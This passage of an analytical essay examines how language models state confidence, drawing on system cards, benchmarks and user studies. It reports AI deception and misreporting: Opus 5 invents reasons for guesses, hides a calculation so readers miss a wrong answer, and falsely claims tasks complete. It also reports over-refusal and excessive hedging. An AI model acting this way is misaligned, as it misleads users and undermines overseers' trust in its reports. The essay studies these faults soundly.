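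Despite this objection, the estimates can still be compared with accuracy, because that comparison doesn't require them to agree with each other. Ghosh and colleagues had all three kinds of signal for 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. They adjusted the stated confidence to fit the models' accuracy before comparing it with the other two. Answering 28% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.202, where lower is better. Stated confidence scored 0.171, the probe 0.152 and agreement among samples 0.147. So the internal signals, whatever they should be called, distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. By ECE alone, stated confidence would have looked best, at 3.7 points against 7.0 for agreement among samples, because after the adjustment it mostly stayed close to the overall success rate.

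The steering results also hold under any theory of what a model's internal confidence is. They show that the model's stated confidence can change while the question and the model's knowledge stay the same.

Most of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Outside researchers can sample repeatedly from a closed model, as Liu and Cohan did with GPT-5, but they cannot probe its activations, so activation evidence about the leading commercial systems has to come from their developers.

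## Reports on deployed systems

Developers have access to their models' activations and to records of how each model behaved in training. They publish some of what they find in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

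### Guesses presented as analysis

The clearest worrying pattern in the final phase of Opus 5's training was that the model gave final answers with more confidence than its working could support. Most of the cases involved mathematics. The evidence comes from the model's attempts at tasks in thousands of practice environments, not from conversations with customers. Tools built on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, summarised about 1.5 million of these attempts and picked out behaviour that was either common or rare but notable. Claude models then read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person checked the noteworthy claims.

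Anthropic judged that the model was unsure by reading the private reasoning it wrote before answering. In one transcript, the model was given a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. It wrote in its reasoning that this was a classic problem whose typical answer is B and that it had no clearer view of the pattern, then settled on B. It told the user that the diagonals on the faces had to meet when the cube was folded and that only one option kept them consistent, although its reasoning contains no such comparison.

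Guessing B was reasonable if the puzzle required a letter. The explanation is the bigger problem, because the model invented a reason for the reader to trust the guess. Answering "B" without an explanation would already have sounded too certain, and the invented argument made it sound even more certain.

This transcript is stronger evidence of unexpressed doubt than a stray "wait" or "hmm", because the answer describes an analysis that is missing from the transcript. Such words may only be a habit of style, as they were for s1.1 on the ladder problem. The model could have compared the diagonals without writing anything down, but its remark about the pattern makes that unlikely.

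The card gives no count of these cases, so readers cannot work out a rate from the word "surprising". The model may also guess more in training tasks than in ordinary conversation, because in training a lucky guess can earn a reward and "I don't know" usually cannot. Anthropic found that the model sometimes used cues in a problem to guess what kind of problem or grader it faced.

More rarely, the model gave an answer different from the one it had reached. In one case, it had to score how likely a program was to compile. It repeatedly arrived at 0.85 in its working, but submitted 0.82 without explanation. The difference is small, but the submitted score is falsely precise because nothing in the working supports 0.82 over 0.85.

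Anthropic also monitors its own staff's use of the model, including some test questions. One of these asked for a firm's net working capital, its short-term assets minus its short-term debts. Opus 5 calculated 5,700 − 2,400 = 3,300, which was not among the options. It then guessed that the expected answer was 3,600 and presented that figure as the result of the subtraction. In its working, it decided to leave out the 2,400 because a reader who saw it would notice that the result was 3,300. This is closer to deception than to overconfidence. Anthropic found misleading accounts at least this serious in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, not counting milder cases in which the model stated a guess too firmly.

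#### Reading the activations

Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder to look beyond a model's written reasoning as it audited expenses. The tool translates the model's activations at each token into a short description. The model noticed that one receipt fell under overlapping rules and would be counted twice, and it wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The tool's descriptions at those same tokens included the idea that a grader might be lenient. The model's final answer gave the double-counted total without the note.

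The company also lists cases in which the model produced invented facts while descriptions of its activations labelled them as fabrications. If the descriptions are right, some of these errors were not honest mistakes, and the information needed to flag them was available inside the model. But the investigators chose transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of Opus 5, so the cases can't show how often this happens. The descriptions are also machine-generated interpretations and may contain errors.

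### What pilot users noticed

Before the release, employees and selected customers tried versions of Opus 5. Employees complained of overconfident and unsupported claims, sometimes based on data the model had made up and often followed by "theatrical retractions". They also described correction loops in which the model kept reconsidering its answer, especially at higher effort settings, and re-checking answers it had already verified. Customers also reported retractions and fabricated data, and said the model sometimes did worse at higher effort settings.

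So correction loops also occur outside trick questions about emojis, though these reports are informal and include no counts. Anthropic notes that such problems were not major themes in the feedback, and that some complaints do not match its own measurements.

The company did have measurements of one of these patterns. As an experiment, it used another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with internal discussions and records. The review found that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them, a pattern that internal measurements suggested was elevated in pilot use. It also found a less familiar source of overconfidence, which is that Opus 5 can pass on claims from other AI agents without verifying them when it divides a job among them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and revised the draft,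 but the card's account of pilot use still contains no figures for retractions. The company plans to develop new measures of overconfidence.

Retractions are also hard to interpret, because a model that retracts more may be making more unfounded claims or retracting a larger share of them. The company's other tests give some reason to suspect the second, since they found that Opus 5 had become much better at disclosing its own poor work. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to count the false claims that the model never retracted.

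### Tests that Opus 5 almost always passed

The purpose-built honesty tests in the same card give a much more flattering picture.

| Test | What happens in it | Result for Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting flawed results | The model analyses a dataset with a planted flaw, or with code that mishandles the data | Noticed the problem every time |
| Overconfidence | The model needs a command for a tool it has never seen, and a colleague's example is wrong | Close to the maximum on a scale from 1 to 5 |
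| Lazy investigation | A computing job fails, and confusing evidence points to a healthy machine | Right on every problem |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | A user or an instruction pushes the model to contradict a belief it has stated | Lied slightly more often than two other Claude models, and less often than the rest |

In the first test, for instance, the existing code might record broken measurements as zero, which would lower any average. The model should point this out instead of just reporting the average. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did equally well, so the test no longer distinguishes between recent models.

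The overconfidence test measures whether the model reads the tool's documentation before running a command that might change something, instead of guessing from the colleague's faulty example. This habit is useful to test, but it is only loosely related to how sure the model sounds when it answers a question.

Anthropic itself points out a flaw in the test of lazy investigation. A careless model might take the healthy machine out of service, but the correct response to every problem is to take no action, so a model that never did anything would get full marks. The older Opus 4.7 outscored the stronger Mythos 5 because it was more hesitant, not because it investigated more thoroughly. Adding problems that require action would fix this, just as researchers mix answerable questions with unanswerable ones.

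MASK concerns lying rather than overconfidence, since the model knows that what it writes is false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives an example. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to write, when instructed, that the moon landing was faked. In its reasoning, it recognised the claim as false and considered the request harmless.

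These results are consistent with the cube puzzle, because a model can be good at checking when it is able to and still be bad at admitting that it has not checked. In the tests about flawed data, commands and failed jobs, the model had something to check, such as documentation or records. In the puzzle, it had no clear pattern to examine but still had to answer.

A developer also decides which tests to run and which results to publish, and a test that a model passes every time cannot reveal any remaining faults. The unflattering findings from training and pilot use deserve more weight than the perfect scores, because a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate them.

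### Claims about finished work

Models now carry out long jobs, such as writing and testing software, and report back at the end. An overconfident model may report that a task is complete, or that the tests pass, without checking. This can do more damage than a factual error, because people delegate such jobs partly to avoid checking every step themselves.

The review of Opus 5's training found that the model sometimes invented a program's output, the contents of a file or a citation for work it had not done. It sometimes blamed a visible defect on its environment and declared the task finished anyway. In one programming task, it wrote "Check sample 1 quickly mentally: trust" in its reasoning, then submitted the program without running it. Anthropic gives no counts for these faults, which it had also seen in earlier models.

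The company compares models using an automated audit. One AI model acts as investigator and plays out about 3,200 simulated sessions with the model under test, and another scores the sessions on several dozen qualities. One of these is "false completion claims", or claims that a task is complete, successful or verified when it isn't. Opus 5 misled users about as often as recent Claude models, or less often, and was much better at disclosing bad or lazy work. Its confessions could be over-dramatic, which matches what the pilot users said about retractions.

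Later models seem to have improved further. In an audit of about 4,100 sessions per model, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than its predecessors and was much less likely to misstate what a user had said or a file contained. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best overall score of any model so far on a version of the audit that also covers longer tasks and impossible ones. However, the score combines many kinds of behaviour, including willingness to help with misuse, so it does not show that Opus 5.5 is less overconfident.

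The audit scores depend heavily on which scenarios the company includes, and Anthropic advises using them mainly to compare models. The audit found fewer cases in Opus 5 than in Opus 4.8 where the working would surprise someone who had read only the answer, yet the cube puzzle is such a case. The choice of scenarios may explain this apparent conflict, since the audit mostly tests how a model behaves when it has an opportunity to do something harmful or dishonest, while the confident guesses in training were mostly about mathematics.

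The judge in the audit of Opus 5 was itself a Claude model, so it might have favoured Opus 5. To test for such favouritism, Anthropic had its models grade transcripts of bad behaviour, sometimes telling them that Claude had written the transcripts and sometimes that another company's model had. Mythos 5.1 was the first since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias towards Claude, but the bias was only 0.1 points on a ten-point scale, too little to explain large differences in the audit.

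### Answering more, and getting more right and wrong

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test from outside the company, shows more directly how often models answer when they should abstain. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, built the test from 6,000 difficult questions in law, health, software engineering and other fields. Models must answer from memory, without searching the web. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention scores 0. Artificial Analysis made 600 of the questions public, and Anthropic uses these in its system cards.

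Opus 5 had a net score of 0.49 on the public questions, meaning that it gave 49 more correct answers than wrong ones per 100 questions. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's and its rate of wrong answers 6% higher. If both figures are percentage points of all questions, Opus 5 gave 11 more correct answers, 6 more wrong answers and 17 fewer abstentions per 100 questions.

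Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm an error does compared with the good a correct answer does. If the two are equal, the change is a net gain of 5 points (11 − 6). If an error does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the change is a net loss of 7 points (11 − 18). The gain and loss balance at a ratio of about 1.8. So the newer model is better for a quiz but might be worse for looking up drug doses.

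Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more wrong answers. Its net score was 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5's but within the margin of error. Since the score hardly changed, the model must have added about one wrong answer for each additional correct one. The scores don't measure whether users could distinguish correct answers from wrong ones by the model's wording.

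These comparisons cannot distinguish a greater willingness to guess from greater knowledge, because a new model may differ from the old one in both. To isolate willingness to guess, a researcher would have to make each model answer every question and count how many it got right among those it had previously declined to answer, as in the test that instructed GPT-5-mini to guess.

#### What the "hallucination rate" counts

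Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + unanswered)

The formula for the hallucination rate leaves out correct answers. If a model gets 60% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 50%, it is wrong on half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of all questions. Someone who mistook the hallucination rate for the share of all questions answered wrongly would overestimate that share by a factor of 2.5.

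The rate can even rise when a model gets better. Suppose a model answers 50 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30, so its rate is 20/(20 + 30), or 40%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, it still gets 20 wrong but abstains on only 10, and its rate rises to 20/(20 + 10), or 67%.

#### The October 2026 board

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its question set, and most scores fell as a result. The highest net scores in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, out of a possible 100, are 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. For two of these models, the published figures are enough to calculate the rest, apart from small rounding errors.

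| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Correct | 59% (calculated) | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% (calculated) | 22% (calculated) |
| Partly right or unanswered | 37% (calculated) | 10% (calculated) |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% (calculated) |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, but it gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. This difference matters most to someone who has received an answer, because about 24% of the answers Fable 5.1 gave were wrong, compared with about 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon, excluding partly right answers.

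Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but did not reach the top three on net score. Its net score was no more than 46, so it must have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly and left about half unanswered or only partly answered. A model with a very low hallucination rate may therefore leave many questions unanswered.

Scores from the system cards are not directly comparable with these. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but Mythos 5.1 scored the equivalent of 57 in Anthropic's test and Fable 5.1 scored 46 on the new board. The new board's harder questions probably account for most of the difference. The use of public questions seems to be less of a concern. Artificial Analysis found that, across 86 models, scores on the public questions averaged within 0.2 points of scores on the private ones, so there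 is no sign that developers have trained their models to do well on the new set's public questions.

The ranking of companies has changed a great deal since Artificial Analysis's first results in November 2025. Only three models then gave more correct answers than wrong ones, and only by a small margin. Claude models had the three lowest hallucination rates. The lowest was under 30%, less than a third of the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google models now have the two lowest rates, and the most knowledgeable Claude model gives wrong answers to most of the questions it does not get right.

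Part of that change must come from the new questions, and part from the rate rising as knowledge grows. But the difference between 69% and 4% is large enough to suggest that how readily a model guesses depends on its developer's aims and is not a fixed property of language models.

The board still measures only one side of unwarranted confidence, because none of its grades records how firmly a model stated an answer.

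### With a search engine

Answering questions from memory also differs from much everyday chatbot use, because many chatbots can now search the web. A model that guesses at a court ruling in a test might look it up in practice. That would replace some confident errors with well-founded answers, and the board would make the product look less reliable than it is.

Search does not remove the problem. The chatbots that the Columbia Journalism Review tested could search the web, yet ChatGPT misidentified most of the articles and rarely expressed doubt. The Review does not sell a model, but the products it tested are now old, and tracing an article from an excerpt is not a typical request. In newer forecasting tests by Qin and Andriushchenko, a search tool also helped the leading models little.

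Links from search also make an answer look as if someone has checked it, even when the linked pages don't support the claim. A test of this effect would ask models the same questions with and without search, and count hedged and unhedged errors separately. Neither the factual test in the system cards nor the AA-Omniscience leaderboard does this.

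## Hedging: how it differs from overconfidence, and how readers take each

Overconfident wording can mislead readers by making a claim sound more certain than the evidence supports. Habitual hedging can also mislead them, because it makes well-supported claims sound doubtful.

Whether a sentence has either fault depends on the evidence the model had. In the table below, the strong evidence is a census table the user pasted into the chat. The weak evidence is general knowledge that the town has between 10,000 and 15,000 people.

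| | Firm wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong evidence** | "The population is 12,847." The wording fits the evidence, and the reader can use the figure. | "It may be around 12,847, but figures vary." The reader has to doubt a number that the model has just read. |
| **Weak evidence** | "The population is 12,847." The reader takes a guess for a count. | "Probably between 10,000 and 15,000." The wording fits the evidence, and the reader knows how far to rely on it. |

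The same sentence is faultless in the first row and overconfident in the second, so nobody can diagnose either error from tone alone.

### Why the two errors are not ends of one dial

A single reply can be both too cautious and too sure, so the two faults are not opposite ends of one scale. For example, a model might write, "I'm an AI and my figures may be out of date, so please check official sources. The town has 12,847 residents, 52.3% of them women." The disclaimer applies to everything in the reply, so readers can't tell from it which claims are doubtful, and the two figures are as firm as they would be without it.

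The picture also fails when many answers are considered together, because the value of hedging depends on which answers are hedged. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, and a reader relies on every firm answer and ignores every hedged one.

| How the model hedges | Answers hedged | Wrong answers the reader trusts | Right answers the reader discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 30 | 0 |
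| Mostly on its wrong answers | 38 | 6 | 14 |
| At random | 38 | about 19 | about 27 |
| Always | 100 | 0 | 70 |

The second and third models hedge equally often. In the second, 90% of the firm answers are right but only 37% of the hedged ones are, so readers can use the wording to judge which answers are likely to be right. In the third, 70% of the answers are right whether firm or hedged, so the wording is no help. Making an overconfident model hedge more could produce either result. If the new hedges are placed at random, a reader who discards hedged answers avoids 11 errors but also loses 27 correct answers.

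Real models seem to cover this whole range. Ulmer and colleagues analysed the wording of five commercial models and found that their use of strengthening and weakening phrases ranged from perfectly correlated with correctness to anti-correlated with it. In the anti-correlated cases, a reader who trusted the more confident-sounding answers would have done worse than one who ignored the wording. The subject and the preceding conversation also heavily influenced how the models expressed doubt.

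Part of the reason may be that people hedge for many purposes besides expressing doubt. The linguistic research that Ulmer and colleagues review shows that speakers hedge to be polite and to avoid blame if they turn out to be wrong, and that they hedge more with people of higher status, such as a manager or teacher. A model trained on human writing could easily pick up these habits and soften a claim because the subject is delicate or the user sounds senior, even though the claim is no less likely to be true.

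Two models might each give the correct option on a test question a probability of 50%, while the first puts the remaining 50% on a wrong option and the second puts it on "I don't know". A score based only on the correct option's probability would be the same for both, though a small shift in probability could lead the first to make a false statement and the second to abstain honestly. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) proposes a score that uses the whole distribution to separate these cases. The paper's case for the score rests on theory and worked examples, and the score applies to questions with a list of options.

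### A practical test for a hedge

Two questions separate a useful hedge from a habitual one. Does it name what is uncertain? And does it change when the evidence changes?

The caveat "Figures vary and depend on many factors" could be attached to any number, so it doesn't help the reader judge a particular one. A reader who is told "This is the 2010 count, and the town has grown since" learns that the figure is probably too low and can look up a newer count. A reader can apply this part of the test to a single answer.

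Testing whether a caveat reflects missing information takes at least two answers. One way is to ask the model something it certainly knows, such as the capital of France, then something obscure, and compare the caveats. A better way is to repeat the original question with the source, such as a census table, pasted in. If the caveat remains, it was not due to the lack of that source.

A hedge should pass both parts, because a model can invent a reason for doubt as easily as it invented a reason for confidence in the cube puzzle. A hedge that passes may still be too weak. In "It is probably 12,847", the doubt is based on missing data, but "probably" is not enough to justify giving five digits, as the test for acknowledge-then-answer replies shows.

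### Evidence that models hedge too much

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic lists "excessive hedging on factual questions and information extraction tasks" among the complaints of employees who tried the model before release. Hedging is harder to justify in extraction tasks, because the user asks for something in a document they have supplied, which usually leaves little to doubt. Anthropic gives no counts, and warns that some of the pilot feedback does not match its own measurements.

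According to the same card, "wet blanket" responses had become slightly more common than in Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic uses the phrase for an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone, which is different from hedging because a response can have that tone whether or not it sounds certain. "That business will fail", for example, is a wet blanket response with no hedge. Users also complained about over-refusal, where the model turned down harmless requests. That is also a separate problem, because it concerns the model's willingness to help and has little to do with how the model handles evidence.

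Sonnet 5 also shows that a model can make both errors in the table. Anthropic's review of its training found a clear increase in invented information, especially where a task lacked what the model needed to solve it. In one case, a user asked for the total price of three water heaters that met certain official specifications, with only the dollar figure in reply. The model had no access to the catalogue or the shop's website. In its private reasoning, it tried $8,200, $8,700 and $7,497, described the uncertainty as "massive", and decided to commit to something, then answered "$8,400.00".

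The instruction to reply with only a number partly explains this, since it left no room for a caveat, but the model still chose to follow it. A person asked to price water heaters without a catalogue would break the format and say they couldn't look up the price. The two zeros after the decimal point also imply accuracy to the cent, even though the competing guesses were $1,200 apart. A general instruction to be more confident would not improve this answer, and one to be more cautious would worsen the hedging that employees had complained about.

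OpenAI seems to have received the same two complaints. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant, a fast model for everyday chat, as reducing both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". An update could hardly reduce both faults if reducing one always increased the other. The notes attribute the change to user feedback, which shows that people noticed both problems, but they contain no measurements of how common either was or how well the update worked.

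Undue caution can affect numbers as well as words. Schwarz (2026), of the forecasting company FutureSearch, presents four cases in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 derived the right answer and cited the correct precedent, but then gave a probability inconsistent with its own analysis. Expert auditors selected these cases, so they show that this happens but not how often. Qin and Andriushchenko, however, found that the same model's 90% ranges contained the true value only 74% of the time. An agent can apparently be underconfident in a conclusion it has reached by reasoning and overconfident in its estimate of a quantity.

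Measurements described earlier support this. Models were underconfident on easy questions, and after other researchers trained the Llama model on long reasoning traces, its answers sounded much less confident although its internal confidence had not fallen.

It is harder to show that a model abstains too often than that it hedges too much, because a high rate of "I don't know" may be justified, as most of GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA were. The agreement check that Kalai and colleagues tried caused a clearer loss, lowering the accuracy of every model they tested.

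### How OpenAI ranks the outcomes

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks possible outcomes from a confident right answer, the best, to a confident wrong one, the worst. Two of its examples illustrate every step. In both, the user asks for the MD5 hash of a word, a 32-character code that a program can compute from any text. A model may have memorised the hash of "hello", which appears in many programming tutorials, but without a suitable tool it has little chance of working out the hash of "gremlin", which doesn't appear in them.

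The points in the last column are made up for illustration, because OpenAI gives an order and no distances.

| Outcome, best first | Example | OpenAI's verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | The correct code for "hello", stated plainly | Compliant | 4 |
| Hedged right answer | The same code after "If I remember correctly" | Minor issues | 3 |
| No answer | "I'm not sure" about "gremlin", with advice to use a tool | Compliant | 0 |
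| Hedged wrong answer | A wrong code for "gremlin" after "I believe" | Violation | −3 |
| Confident wrong answer | The same wrong code, stated plainly | Violation, and worse | −7 |

The verdicts do not follow the order of the ranking. Declining to answer is rated fully compliant for "gremlin", while a correct but hedged answer for "hello" is rated as having minor issues. OpenAI evidently judges each reply against the best one available for that question, which is close to judging whether the reply is as certain as it should be.

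Another reply about "hello" recommends a tool, explains that this particular code is widespread on the web, and presents it as something the model recalls. OpenAI marks this reply compliant. Both replies contain the same correct answer, but OpenAI rates the one that gives a reason for its qualification above the one with a vague "if I remember correctly".

A model has to choose its wording before it knows which outcome it will get, so the ranking becomes a rule only when someone adds distances. With the points above, a model that has probability p of being right should prefer a firm answer to a hedged one when

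4p − 7(1 − p) > 3p − 3(1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 4(1 − p), or p above 80%. It should prefer a hedged answer to none when 3p is more than 3(1 − p), or p above 50%. Below 50% it should decline.

If errors do four times as much harm, as they might with a drug dose, the penalties become −12 and −28. The model should then decline below 80%, hedge between 80% and about 94%, and speak firmly only above that. It should now hedge some answers it would have given firmly, and decline to answer many questions where it would have hedged. Under OpenAI's similar but less exact rule of thumb, a model should express uncertainty when doing so would or should change what the user does, and be more explicit about it when a mistake could have serious consequences.

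OpenAI also treats needless hedging as a fault. In its example, a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. OpenAI labels "Yes, of course they should!" compliant and labels a reply that calls this a complex question with many perspectives a violation.

#### Rules for numbers

By default, the Spec has models express doubt in ordinary language and avoid percentages unless asked for them. For uncertain quantities, models should use round numbers with words such as "about", or give a range. For example, a model asked how many large animal species died out in the last ice age could answer "over 100" or "100-150", but answering "127" would violate the Spec.

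Another example breaks this rule. Asked for the population of Paraguay, the model in the compliant reply searches the web and gives "approximately 6,972,807", an estimate for one day in January 2025. OpenAI contrasts this with a reply that gives the 2022 census count of 6,109,644, which it faults for being out of date. The two figures differ by about 860,000. Growth since 2022 may account for some of that gap, but when sources differ this much, an estimate exact to the person is false precision, and adding "approximately" barely helps. "Between 6 and 7 million, depending on the source" would have followed OpenAI's advice.

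#### How current the rules are, and whether models follow them

OpenAI revised the Spec in December 2025 and again on 18 August 2026. The release notes mention no change to the ranking in either revision. But the August update clarifies how models should treat false or unsupported premises and adds a section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", so the advice around the ranking has probably changed.

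The Spec describes intended behaviour, and models follow it imperfectly. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) ran OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations written to test its rules. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These scores cover the whole document, with no separate figure for expressing uncertainty. The conversations cover 225 rules, an average of fewer than three per rule, which is too few to measure compliance with any one rule well. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also scored highest, though Guo and Wolfe checked the grading instructions against human labels.

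### What readers do with firm and hedged answers

Research on human conversation gives reasons to doubt that anyone takes hedges at face value, which was the assumption behind the table of 100 answers. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it described a common event than a rare one. Listeners also know that speakers soften bad news, and adjust for it. In one study, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when a speaker applied it to deafness than to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common in the study.

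That adjustment could mislead people who use chatbots for medical questions. If an answer calls a symptom "possibly" a sign of something serious only because that can't be ruled out, a worried reader may take the word as a tactful warning. The hedge would then strengthen the reader's belief in the claim instead of weakening it.

Numbers avoid some of these problems. Ulmer and colleagues report that speakers tend to prefer words and listeners numbers, although this varies with the subject, and people with weak numeracy may misread percentages. OpenAI's default of using words matches what speakers prefer, but it does spare readers figures such as "87%" that the model cannot support.

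In experiments, people trust AI-generated answers too much when nothing in the wording discourages it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers and explanations from language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect each model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

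The second improvement matters more. A blanket warning could have reduced the average overestimate by lowering everyone's estimates, but only wording that varied from answer to answer could have helped readers pick out the bad ones. The effect of length shows that readers also take confidence from features other than hedges, so a long hedged answer may still persuade them.

How a model phrases its doubt may matter too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often, and gave more accurate answers themselves. An exploratory analysis suggested that they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. An impersonal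 hedge such as "It's not clear, but" had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This is modest evidence that first-person hedges have a stronger effect, because a significant result for one phrasing and a nonsignificant result for the other do not show that the two differ.

The gain in accuracy also depended on how often the engine was wrong. A hedge that makes people less willing to agree with an answer helps when the answer is false and does harm when it is true. If a model is right 98% of the time, putting the same hedge before every reply would mostly lead people to reject correct answers.

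#### What each error costs

Trusting a wrong answer can lead to a wrong dose or a citation to a nonexistent case, and the person may not find out until the harm is done. Ignoring a right answer usually wastes time, because the person looks elsewhere. It does more harm when there is nowhere else to look, or when the person falls back on a belief of their own that is worse than the model's answer. If every reply carries the same caution, a patient may dismiss a correct warning about two medicines, and over-hedging then harms them just as a confident mistake could.

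Needless hedges probably also weaken the useful ones. Someone who has read "please consult a professional" under many harmless answers has little reason to notice it when it matters.

### The objection that users prefer confident answers

Some developers might accept all this and still expect to lose customers by expressing honest doubt, and some evidence supports them. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined the human preference data that developers use in post-training and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. In their experiments, users also relied heavily on models' answers whether or not the wording marked them as certain, which suggests that a plain statement is persuasive enough without "definitely". In the study by Kim and colleagues, the hedges that improved people's accuracy also lowered their confidence in the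 system.

In that last result, the people who thought less of the system got more out of it, which shows what is wrong with using preference as the measure. Raters usually compare two answers before learning which is true, so they see the appeal of the confident one but not yet the harm if it is wrong. Ulmer and colleagues review studies of human speakers which found that confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility once they prove inaccurate, while trust in speakers who hedge holds up better.

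Users who complain about caveats such as "figures vary and depend on many factors" may be objecting to a sentence that contains no information, so their complaints don't show that they want more certainty. The feedback behind the GPT-5.3 Instant update evidently also included annoyance with an overly declarative style. A fair test would give people equally accurate answers with specific hedges, boilerplate hedges or no hedges, let them learn over some weeks which answers had been right, and record their satisfaction and the decisions they made.

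People penalize misplaced confidence only when they discover the error. Over weeks of working together, they can learn that a colleague is often sure and often wrong. But someone who asks a chatbot for the population of a town, reads "12,847" and closes the window will probably never learn that the number was a guess, and may remember only that the answer was clear.

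## Trials of remedies

Most users never find out that an answer was a guess, so a remedy has to work before they read it. The easiest way to reduce overconfidence is to lower all of a model's stated confidence, but this doesn't help readers tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and states 85% confidence every time. One developer subtracts 15 points from every score, which makes the stated confidence match the model's overall accuracy but leaves it the same for every answer. Another trains the model to state 90% on 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% on the other 40, of which 16 are right, so readers can see which answers are more reliable.

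| | Mean confidence | Expected calibration error (ECE) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 85% | 15 points | 50% |
| After subtracting 15 points | 70% | 0 | 50% |
| After training | 70% | 0 | 79% |

The ranking score, which researchers call AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random confidence scores would give 50%. Subtracting the same amount from every score can't change the AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. Subtracting a fixed amount also works for only one level of difficulty. On easier questions, where the model gets 95% right, a stated confidence of 70% would be 25 points too low.

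Conformal correction has a similar weakness because it widens every numerical range by the same amount. Steering a model towards a probe's estimate can do better because the estimate varies by question.

### Asking for confidence without the answer

The easiest remedies to apply change only the prompt. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave models ten questions at a time and asked how many they could answer correctly, and they asked for the answers in a separate prompt. They called this method answer-free confidence estimation, and used it because they suspected that answering interferes with judging the chance of being right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two tasks more mildly, by presenting the model's answer as the user's text.

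The tests used multiple-choice science questions from high school to doctoral level. The table gives ECE in points, averaged over nine sets of questions and then for college biology alone.

| Model | Average, usual prompt | Average, answer-free | Biology, usual prompt | Biology, answer-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 14.5 | 1.4 | 17.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 13.8 | 4.2 | 17.1 |
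| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 13.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

(The paper's own column of averages swaps Claude and GPT-4o, so the 58% improvement it credits to GPT-4o is really Claude's. GPT-4o's was 43%.)

The biology questions were easy, and the models got roughly 90% of them right. Llama and Claude, which had been well calibrated on these questions, became underconfident. Their confidence stayed nearly the same however hard the questions were, so much of their average improvement came from lowering it on all questions. GPT-4o's confidence followed difficulty more closely, which is a real gain.

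Even GPT-4o overshot on open-ended questions. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, its mean confidence was 87% with the usual prompt, when it got 31% right. With the answer-free prompt, its mean confidence was 25% and it got 36% right, so it went from 56 points too high to 11 points too low. (The paper reports an ECE of 6 points for the answer-free prompt, which can't be right, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy.)

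The method barely reduces accuracy, since the model still answers every question. But an estimate such as "seven out of ten" doesn't show which three answers to doubt. It could help a developer decide whether to trust a model with a type of task, and is much less useful to someone with a single question.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Kalai and colleagues want to change how tests grade a guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the training reward instead. Their model writes an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence score. It then receives

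reward = c − (q − c)²

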